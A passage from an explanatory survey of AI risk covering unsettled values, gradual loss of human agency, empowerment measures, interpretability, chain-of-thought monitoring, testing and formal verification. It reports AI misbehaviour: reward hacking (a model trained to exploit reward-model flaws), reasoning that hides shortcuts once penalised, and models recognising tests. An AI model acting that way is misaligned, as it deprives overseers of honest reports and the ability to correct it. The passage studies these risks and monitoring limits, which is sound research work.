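Wider participation does not guarantee better values either. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. A public consultation on AI norms in a slave-owning society might well have endorsed slavery, especially if enslaved people had no say. This is a much stronger reason to include those affected and keep the norms open to revision than to hand the decision to a smaller group, which can have the same prejudices.

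When people still disagree, a majority can overrule the rest, or different communities can have different models. Separate models work well for religious advice or styles of teaching, but they don't resolve disputes about whether any community may build a dangerous system or how a community treats its own dissenters.

### Keeping options open

If nobody can settle these questions soon, people can try to keep them open. Doing so would protect what Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, calls "normative option value", the ability to do the best thing eventually, with the most resources. Unlike the other remedies, this one is useful whether people don't know their values, disagree about them or have values that are still changing.

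One remedy is to avoid giving AI systems values of their own. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the alignment researcher Max Harms argues that the only safe design is a system that has no views about how the world should be and defers entirely to its human operators. Such a system would not lock in a philosophical mistake by itself, but its operators could. Anyone who sees concentrated power as the hazard will also want to know who the operators are and who can remove them.

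Keeping options open postpones disagreements without resolving them, and some people will not see the delay as neutral. Someone who believes that farm animals are suffering terribly now will not want to wait a century while philosophers discuss it. Dai also observes that the vast majority of people do not care about working out what is right through careful philosophical reasoning. Politicians therefore have little reason to give up present benefits to keep the question open.

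### Agreement on a few outcomes

Preventing a catastrophe may not require answers to most of these questions. People who disagree about fairness, religion and the treatment of animals almost all want humanity to survive. Perry thinks people function perfectly well without a full description of their values. Yudkowsky held that preventing things takes less consensus than steering humanity towards a particular future.

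The reply is stronger if AI systems can have imperfect values without being disastrous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions the argument that if AI systems' motives differ from ours, the world they would most want would contain almost nothing of value. Like Grace, he points to how much current systems learn from human examples.

Many remedies seem to need only wide agreement on a few outcomes. A government can require AI systems to have a working off switch, or forbid them to help make biological weapons, without a theory of the good life, so it has little reason to wait for philosophers to agree on one.

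A short list of values works as a set of limits on systems that people can still correct, and it has less to cover when a system's powers are narrower. It is much less adequate as the whole objective of a powerful system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that a system told only to keep humanity alive might do so in conditions that people would hate.

People can also agree on an outcome but disagree about what to sacrifice for it, as they would over the constant surveillance that Bostrom considered. Nor do they entirely agree on which outcomes are catastrophes. Carlsmith and the superforecasters, for example, differed over permanent disempowerment. Extinction is the easiest outcome to agree on. Unsettled values matter most for futures in which people survive but can no longer change course, because people may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

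## Loss of human agency

People could lose the ability to change course even if every AI system did exactly what they asked. Suppose doctors at a hospital accept an AI booking agent's suggestions because the suggestions are usually good. After ten years, nobody on the staff may know how to run the waiting list without it, and patients may no longer expect a say. Some writers therefore think people should protect human agency itself. They worry that AI will change what individuals want, and that governments and companies will stop needing people.

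### Advice that changes the goal

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a system aligned with people's intentions can change those intentions. In their description, such a system chooses whatever action it expects a person to approve of, given the person's goals. But those goals depend partly on the person's surroundings, which include the system's advice. The system can therefore earn approval by serving a goal or, without seeking power or deceiving anyone, by moving the person towards a goal that is easier to serve.

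A patient might ask an AI adviser to help her get back to mountain walking after an injury. Recovery would take a year and might fail, whereas a stroll in the park would please her today. If the adviser learns from her ratings, it may suggest the park more and more often, with her approval each time, until she stops thinking about mountains.

She might not notice the change, because people can feel in control when they aren't. Mitelut and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which researchers predicted simple choices, such as which hand would press a button, better than chance several seconds before the movement. These results are a reason to doubt introspection, but they are weak evidence that AI could redirect someone's goals over several years.

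A reader of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, an online summary of the paper, objected that wanting to have choices is itself a human value, so a system that learned human values would protect it. The reply was that values are flexible, and a system that weighs agency against everything else may gradually trade it away. The objection seems right for a system that learns how much people value their agency before it starts to influence them, but less convincing for one that keeps learning from people whose values it has already changed.

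### A formal definition of agency preservation

Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency as the future availability of goals that would contribute to their well-being. Let f(g) be the value of goal g, taking into account how much it would contribute and whether the person could achieve it. Total agency is the sum over all the person's goals:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

With a plain total, a big gain in one goal could make up for the complete loss of another. To prevent this, they evaluate an action by a weighted sum of the values the goals would have afterwards:

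K = U₁f(g₁) + U₂f(g₂) + … + Uₙf(gₙ)

Here U is a penalty factor ζ for any goal whose value has fallen, and 1 for every other goal. Under this proposal, the sum extends to everyone the action affects, and an AI system should choose the action with the highest total of K and the ordinary reward for its task.

Suppose a person has three goals worth 5, 3 and 2, for a total of 10. An action would raise the first to 9 and cut the second to 1. The plain total rises to 12, but multiplying the reduced goal's value by ζ = −2 gives a weighted sum of 9 − 2 + 2 = 9, so the action counts as a loss. If the action instead destroys the second goal, the weighted sum is 9 + (ζ × 0) + 2 = 11, whatever ζ is. The formula therefore fails in the case it was meant for, and with ζ = −2, destroying a goal scores higher than damaging it. Subtracting a multiple of the value lost from the plain total would fix this. With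 a multiple of two, damaging the goal scores 12 − 4 = 8 and destroying it scores 11 − 6 = 5, both worse than doing nothing.

The practical problem is harder to fix. Mitelut and colleagues accept that nobody could calculate how every action would affect everyone's future goals. As a first step, they suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These checks might stop a system from helping to enslave people or arrest them arbitrarily, but they would not help the patient who has forgotten about mountains.

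### Simulated nudges

Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person choosing repeatedly among four actions. In the first version, the actions gave rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% respectively, so the average reward was 1 for each. An AI system that learned by watching should have rated them equally, but runs of good and bad luck affected its estimates, and it ranked the third action best 31% of the time and the fourth only 18%.

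In the next version, the value the person placed on each action also drifted at random. The person still chose all four actions at similar rates after 10,000 steps. The researchers then added an AI system that recommended whichever action it estimated the person valued most, and they assumed that each recommendation slightly raised that action's value. This effect was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but one action eventually crowded out the other three. The person also collected much more reward than without the AI, so the system counted as helpful by the usual measure.

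A small nudge can matter when it is repeated in the same direction, because random influences mostly cancel out. If 10,000 random influences each move a value up or down by one unit, it typically ends up about 100 units from where it began. The same number of nudges in one direction, each 1/200 of a unit, moves it 50 units. Each nudge also makes the system more likely to recommend the same action again.

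The result follows almost entirely from the assumptions. The simulated person never gets bored, hears no competing advice and cannot decide to ignore the AI. The researchers also chose the size of the nudge without measuring it in real users. When they gave the system only the person's original values, fewer options disappeared, but some still did. A hard limit on how far the system could shift a value preserved the options, a finding the researchers call a "trivial result". The model is a reason to measure small, consistent influences, but it does not show how strong they are.

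### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. It has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
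3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. When people lose influence over one system, they become more likely to lose it over the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

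Flint had also observed that powerful institutions have always needed people as components. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions serve people in large part because of this need.

Most people have money because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't, and fewer people will train for jobs they expect to disappear. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, workers would earn as much in total as before, but their pay would be a much smaller share of output. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

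Ideas have also needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then get other companies' models to produce the same character. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily.

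States listen to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its citizens. Human police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, so a government has to avoid antagonising them. An automated force removes this check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they start.

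People may not be able to rely on one system, such as the state, to protect them from another, such as the economy. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. Companies that profit from AI would also have money to lobby and advertise against such measures.

The comparison with rentier states is suggestive, but there are counterexamples. Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. Retired people do little paid work but have considerable political influence in many countries because they vote. People can therefore keep their political representation when the state has less economic need of them, at least while most other citizens still work and the officials who count the votes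 are human. Nobody knows whether representation would survive if almost no one's work were needed, because no society has been in that position.

### Collapse, drift and resistance

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts sudden, decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones. Gradual disempowerment also builds up slowly, but unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, it does not have to end in collapse. The economy could be growing and crime falling while people's influence disappears.

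This difference affects the remedies, because backup systems and emergency plans make a collapse less likely but could also keep an AI-run economy going after people had lost control of it. Ordinary statistics might not show that loss of control, so Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of output, how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become.

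Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both slow scenarios leave out meaningful resistance as each change reinforces the next and society slides towards disaster. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, so that some trends stall or reverse. People may even react before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of insolvency can start a run that ruins a sound bank. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

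People may resist losing control to AI, which is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline in human influence. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, though mainly to explain why it might fail. Its success probably depends on timing. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the workers, and a tax revolt hurts a government that needs the revenue. If people wait until AI has replaced them, they may still object but will have much less to withhold. Resistance is also risky, since a violent conflict over AI could be a disaster even if people won.

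### AI risk as a problem of poor institutions

Another account also focuses on institutions but reaches a different conclusion. It assumes that billions of AI agents will eventually help manage the economy and government, and that trying to prevent this would mostly delay it. The main AI risk is then going through the transition with poor institutions. Good ones would have predictable laws, incentives that make peaceful trade worthwhile, and enough flexibility to adapt without collapsing. Alignment still matters on this account, but how much companies invest in it depends on their incentives.

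This account gives three reasons for rejecting the picture of humans against machines. That picture wrongly suggests that people can or should keep complete control of AI systems forever. It attributes coups to the personal values of those who carry them out, when weak laws and bad incentives may matter more. It also assumes that all AI systems would take the same side, whereas a future conflict would more likely set some people and AI systems against others.

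One of its proposals is to let AI systems own themselves, which could make rebellion less likely, because systems that own nothing, not even their own labour, may have a reason to rebel. This conflicts directly with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which suggests restricting AI ownership of assets because AI systems that own property could accumulate the economic influence that people lose. Each remedy might worsen the problem that the other is meant to solve.

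The institutional account explains convincingly how conflicts would probably divide people and AI systems, but it is weaker on why institutions would keep protecting people once AI systems did most of the work. Predictable property law helps those who own something, so it might do little for people with little property and no wages. Coups can depend on values as well as incentives, since Petrov and Arkhipov held back despite institutional pressure to act.

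### Agency in real and simulated AI use

Two studies have measured how AI assistants affect users' agency on a large scale. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model scored the answers by deducting points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
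|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid manipulating values | Cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Leave important decisions to the user | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
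| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

More capable models did not always do better. The newest models tested asked for missing information much more often than older ones, scoring 62% to 81%. But Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while their Claude 4 successors scored only 12% to 24%. Companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. The raters agreed only weakly, which suggests that people differ over what supporting someone's agency means.

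In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

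Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe cases of any kind was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% in those about software development. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent messages the AI wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

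The rates of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice don't necessarily return to say so. The 8% figure is also uncertain. The classifier was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, and calling a mild case moderate would change the figure. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. This supports Mitelut and colleagues' worry about systems that learn from approval better than their simulation does. But the evidence is about individual conversations, and cannot show whether people are losing influence over companies or governments.

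### Choosing to delegate

High approval may also mean that people like to delegate. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to AI is not harmful in itself. A sailor with satellite navigation may lose the skill of navigating by the stars, but she can still go where she wants.

People also seem to distinguish between handing over work and handing over decisions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI agent should do, how closely they should stay involved, and who should make the important decisions. They also wanted to keep some activities because they valued doing them. The study therefore recommends agents that let users choose which steps need their approval.

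*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) is a study of trust and regret after delegation, in which 20 computer science students had sessions of about 45 minutes with an agent that could send emails and run commands. Sessions this short can't show whether someone's judgement weakens over years of use. Students who understand chatbots may also delegate differently from pensioners who don't.

Willing delegation can still produce a result nobody chose. Each hospital in a region may freely adopt the same booking agent, but once they all have, a patient who wants a human clerk can't find one. Users' satisfaction also doesn't prove that they chose freely. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them and expressed no regret.

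### Rewarding AI for keeping options open

One technical remedy is to reward AI systems for giving people more control over what happens next. The usual measure of this control is empowerment, the maximum mutual information I(A; S), in bits, between a person's action A and the resulting state of the world S. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. If each action reliably produces one outcome, empowerment is log₂ n, where n is the number of different outcomes the person can bring about.

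A patient who can choose among four hospitals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control. If the booking agent removes two of them, she has 1 bit. If the form still lists all four but the agent ignores her choice and assigns one at random, she has 0 bits, even if she feels in control.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses empowerment as a stand-in for what the user wants. The assistant completes the obvious and general parts of a task, so it doesn't have to learn the user's preferences first. This is attractive if people's values are unsettled, because options can be useful to someone who hasn't decided what to do with them.

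Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment helped the bystander in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, it also lowered the user's reward. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each person's options should count.

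Counting options also ignores how much they matter to people. By this measure, a patient offered 16 appointment times at a hospital that cannot treat her has more empowerment (4 bits) than one offered the right operation on either of two days (1 bit). Mitelut and colleagues avoid this by weighting each goal by its contribution to well-being, but the system then needs information about what is good for people. Measures of empowerment were supposed to work without knowledge of human values, but the more accurately they reflect what matters, the more of that knowledge they require.

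A system that guards people's agency could also become paternalistic. Marrying, having a child and joining a monastery all close off options, and many people choose them for that reason. Sturgeon and colleagues deduct points when a model makes a major decision for a user who has explicitly asked it to, though they acknowledge that some users would prefer a lower-scoring model. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems will increasingly have to judge effects on agency because people will be unable to. If such a system could block people's choices, it would take away some of the agency it was meant to protect. A better rule might let people give up their own options once they understand the consequences, but forbid the system from removing any without their agreement.

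### Rights to contest and leave

Legal rights depend less on the AI system's judgement. A right to contest a decision would let patients challenge their removal from the waiting list. For this to work, the hospital has to tell them about the removal, give a reason they can dispute, and employ someone with the authority and time to reverse it. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and patients contest 2% of them, hearing the 200 appeals at half an hour each takes 100 hours, a full day's work for about 13 people. A hospital that bought the agent to save on staff will be tempted to let another AI system hear the appeals.

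A right to leave protects people only if they have somewhere else to go. Kulveit and colleagues expect that avoiding AI will get harder as more of culture and social life comes to depend on it, and that some activities may become impossible without it, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the courts. Governments could keep an alternative available by requiring hospitals to offer a human clerk, or by making it easy to move records to another provider. These rights help most against particular bad decisions, and much less against a gradual change in what everyone wants, because people rarely appeal against something they have come to like.

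### Keeping people necessary or represented

Kulveit and colleagues also propose laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxes on AI revenue to support people and pay for human participation in important fields. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more such a limit costs, the stronger the reason to evade it, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. A job that exists only because the law requires it also gives the worker less leverage than one the employer needs, since a government can repeal the law.

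Representation does not require people to be economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at the speed of the systems they deal with. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight and warn a citizen about the clause that affects her pension. But how well greater democratic control works depends on people's opinions, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could leave a state more exposed to harmful cultural changes. The delegate would also advise the citizen every day while learning what she wants, so it could gradually change the views it was supposed to represent.

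## Understanding that lags behind capability

Citizens could rely on AI delegates more safely if someone could explain how the delegates reach their advice. Some researchers see the lack of such explanations as the root problem with advanced AI. Because developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, they cannot explain why the systems work. An engineer can usually say what each beam of a bridge is for and calculate the load that would break it, but nobody can do the same for a large language model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

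Poor understanding of AI does little harm by itself, but it becomes dangerous as AI capabilities grow and people come to depend on systems whose failures they cannot foresee. Grey and Segerie treat unpredictability as making every other AI risk worse, because new abilities often appear sooner than experts expect and safety measures arrive late.

People lack three kinds of understanding, and each calls for its own remedy:

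| What people don't know | Example from the hospital | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What happens inside the system | What led the booking agent to remove this patient | Interpretability, research that explains a system's behaviour from its internal workings |
| What the system will do in new situations | How the agent will behave when an epidemic triples the waiting list | Testing, theory and proof |
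| Whether to believe what AI tells them | Whether the minister should accept the agent's report that nobody came to harm | Better public reasoning |

Progress on one kind of understanding may not help with the others. A complete diagram of how the agent works could be too complicated to produce a forecast from, and an accurate forecast is of little use to the public if people can't tell it from advertising.

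### Why a better player is harder to predict

A system's actions are especially hard to predict when it is better at a task than the people who made it. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not know what it would do next. But they knew it chose its moves to win, so they could still predict that it would probably beat them. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of less confidence about a system's actions and more confidence about their outcome. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself.

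Suppose a spectator has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will make, so she gives each a 5% chance. Suppose also that another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with the probabilities she would give. Her forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. She should also take an odd move by Deep Blue as a sign that it has found something she missed, while an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

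The programmers were confident in the outcome because they knew the goal, having written it themselves. Developers of a trained system don't write its goal, and because of the inner alignment problem, they can't assume it matches the reward, so they may be unable to predict either the system's actions or the outcome. If the booking agent suddenly moves 40 operations to a Sunday, the hospital can't tell whether this is an excellent schedule or the start of a disaster.

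The difficulty has limits. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so no machine can surprise them by playing better. *Vingean uncertainty* also argues that people can know some things about minds more capable than their own. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

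People cannot make a system safe by approving a list of what it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to AI systems that build more capable successors. Whoever approves a successor's design won't know exactly what the successor will do, so they need general reasons to expect good results.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers look for such reasons in the network itself. A single unit in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, so examining units one at a time reveals little. In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* addressed this by training a second network to rewrite the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of a few "features" out of as many as 34 million. Many features matched something people recognise, such as errors in computer code or the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened the bridge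 feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature influenced the model's behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025, traced how features affect each other. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which did not match what had happened inside it.

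"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. This matters for safety because, if most of the computation is unexplained, failing to find a feature for deception is very little evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, although finding one shows that it does.

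Interpretability can nevertheless help investigators who suspect a problem. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used to score it. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its internal workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, so interpretability only partly explains their success.

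Other laboratories have adjusted their aims. In 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that feature dictionaries were worse at spotting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, and gave work on them lower priority. OpenAI researchers tried building more understandable models by forcing most of their connections to zero. The resulting mechanisms were much simpler, but the models needed at least a hundred times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. This is practical for research on small models but not for a commercial product.

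Researchers can therefore use these methods to answer some specific questions about a model, but not yet to rule out a dangerous goal. The methods have probably improved since 2025, particularly because AI agents can do much of the work, but the models being studied have improved too.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is an easier way for developers to learn about them. If the booking agent writes that removing a patient would improve its figures, a person or another AI system can stop it before it acts.

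Checking a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what determines the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a problem, but finding no problem in it is weak evidence that there is none.

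Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which on its own would have suggested that the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them, which someone relying on the written reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

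A warning sign becomes less informative when developers train a system not to show it. If they penalise a model for writing about misbehaviour, it can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour or by no longer writing about it. The same problem could affect interpretability. If developers trained a model until a detector of its internal activity no longer registered deception, they might get an honest model or one whose deception the detector could not recognise, and they could no longer use the detector to tell which. To keep a monitoring tool reliable, developers have to leave it out of training, even when it reveals behaviour they want to train away.

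They can break this rule without meaning to, as Google did. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists several reasons to expect written reasoning to become less useful, including accidental pressure during training and new designs that do not reason in writing. It also lists penalties for long answers, which encourage models to compress their reasoning. AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were already weakening.

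### Testing behaviour and explaining training

Developers can also study a system's behaviour without explaining the mechanism behind it. The simplest way is to test it in many situations, but this gives limited assurance about rare failures. If an agent completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious failure is below about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that performs ten million tasks would fail about 30,000 times.

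Even this calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both. An agent's power and circumstances may change after release. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's researchers value a model's written reasoning partly because it can reveal whether the model knows this and behaves differently as a result.

A theory of training could predict behaviour that has not appeared in any test. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures responsible, so that researchers can test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for signs of scheming, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood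 Research.

A very simplified example shows why such pressures are worth measuring. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task contain some trait, such as overstating its confidence. Attempts with the trait are rewarded 60% of the time, and the others 40% of the time. If each round of training makes the model imitate its rewarded attempts, the odds of the trait rise by half every round. The trait appears in 14% of attempts after one round and 87% after ten. This happens even though nobody chose to reward overconfidence, and even if overconfidence doesn't cause the higher reward rate. A developer who measured the pressure after the first round could change the reward before the trait appeared in most attempts.

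This kind of theory is still new, and it can only track traits that somebody has thought to measure. That is a serious limitation when the worry is about behaviour nobody expects.

### What proof can guarantee

Formal verification offers much stronger guarantees than testing. Someone writes down exactly what a program must do, then proves mathematically that it always does so. A proof checker, a small and well-tested program, confirms every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that verification used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

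Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude for formal verification of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed them many random inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program crash. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

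The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They rule out crashes and memory errors, but not wrong answers.

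People can trust Claude's computer-checked proofs without understanding how Claude found them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reported that Claude had written a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need well over a year to finish it. But the theorem fits in a sentence, so people can check that Claude proved the right statement and leave the proof to the checker.

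A developer cannot yet prove in the same way that an AI system will behave safely. The main obstacle is specifying what to prove, since a proof based on a poor definition would guarantee the wrong thing. "The program never crashes" and "the agent never removes a patient without recording a reason" have exact meanings, but nobody has an exact definition of removing a patient unfairly, let alone of safe behaviour in general.

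Even with a good definition, the proof would need a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings. Whether a message harms someone depends on who reads it, and no model of people is nearly as accurate as a model of a processor. Trained networks are also hard to prove things about because they have no known division into parts with separate purposes. Programmers divide ordinary software this way, so a prover can establish something about each part and combine the results. Researchers have proved narrow properties of some networks, such as that slight changes to a picture will not alter how a network classifies it, but this falls far short of proving a network safe.

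Verification can restrict an AI system even if nobody understands it. For example, a hospital that uses an AI agent to book appointments could prove that its record-keeping software deletes nothing without a clerk's digital key. That guarantee would hold whatever goal the agent had learned, but it would not stop the agent from persuading the clerk to use the key.

### Judging what AI tells people

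The clerk's problem is one that many people now face, since they increasingly depend on AI for information they cannot check. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, examine the danger to society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The paper has 30 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several psychologists who study misinformation. It describes three main mechanisms:

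- **Persuasion and manipulation.** People can use AI to manipulate voters or markets, radicalise others or escalate a conflict. AI can also mislead people when nobody intends it, for example by flattering them.
- **Cognitive offloading.** People hand over mental work to AI in a way that differs in kind from their use of earlier technologies, and their own abilities may decline.
- **Feedback loops.** People and AI systems learn from each other's output, and AI systems learn from other AI systems. This narrows the range of ideas they all draw on. It is already making ideas more alike, and it might eventually split society into groups with little in common.

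Yang and colleagues think the mechanisms probably strengthen each other. For instance, people who no longer practise judging arguments may be easier to persuade, and if AI wrote most of what they read, a second opinion may repeat the first. There is evidence for the separate mechanisms, but the claim that they strengthen each other is more of an inference.

The evidence on offloading has become stronger. Earlier studies mostly relied on surveys and interviews, which cannot show whether AI weakens people's thinking or people who think less use more AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of randomised trials, which can separate the two. People who had help from AI gave up sooner and did worse without it. The paper treats this as a form of misalignment, because developers reward AI systems for being helpful immediately, not for what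 their users can do later. It also presents the result as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but drawing conclusions about institutions from trials on individuals is a large step.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that solves problems people haven't yet put into words could weaken their curiosity, including their ability to notice what they don't know. The paper also acknowledges that such agents can give ordinary users knowledge that only experts used to have. For example, a patient who can understand her own test results can argue more effectively with the hospital.

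AI could improve public reasoning as well as damage it. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* argues that AI will greatly affect how people discover facts, make forecasts and spread information, and that important decisions should rest on unbiased beliefs that use as much evidence as practical. Yang and colleagues agree that AI could be a powerful way to achieve this, but do not expect it to happen by default. Their solutions include changes to AI systems, to how people use them, and to institutions and incentives.

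One practical step would be to check an AI's forecasts against what happens. If the health ministry's AI adviser assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 forecasts and only 70 come true, the minister can tell that it is overconfident without understanding how it works. This works well for forecasts of next month's waiting times but badly for questions like whether to hand the whole health service over to AI, which people face once and whose results may take decades to appear. Training has the same weakness, because developers can get plenty of automatic feedback on mathematics and code but very little on long-term strategy. AI may therefore become good at arguing for a policy before it is good at judging one. Companies also have a commercial reason to train their models not to give warnings about AI development.

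### Objections to putting understanding first

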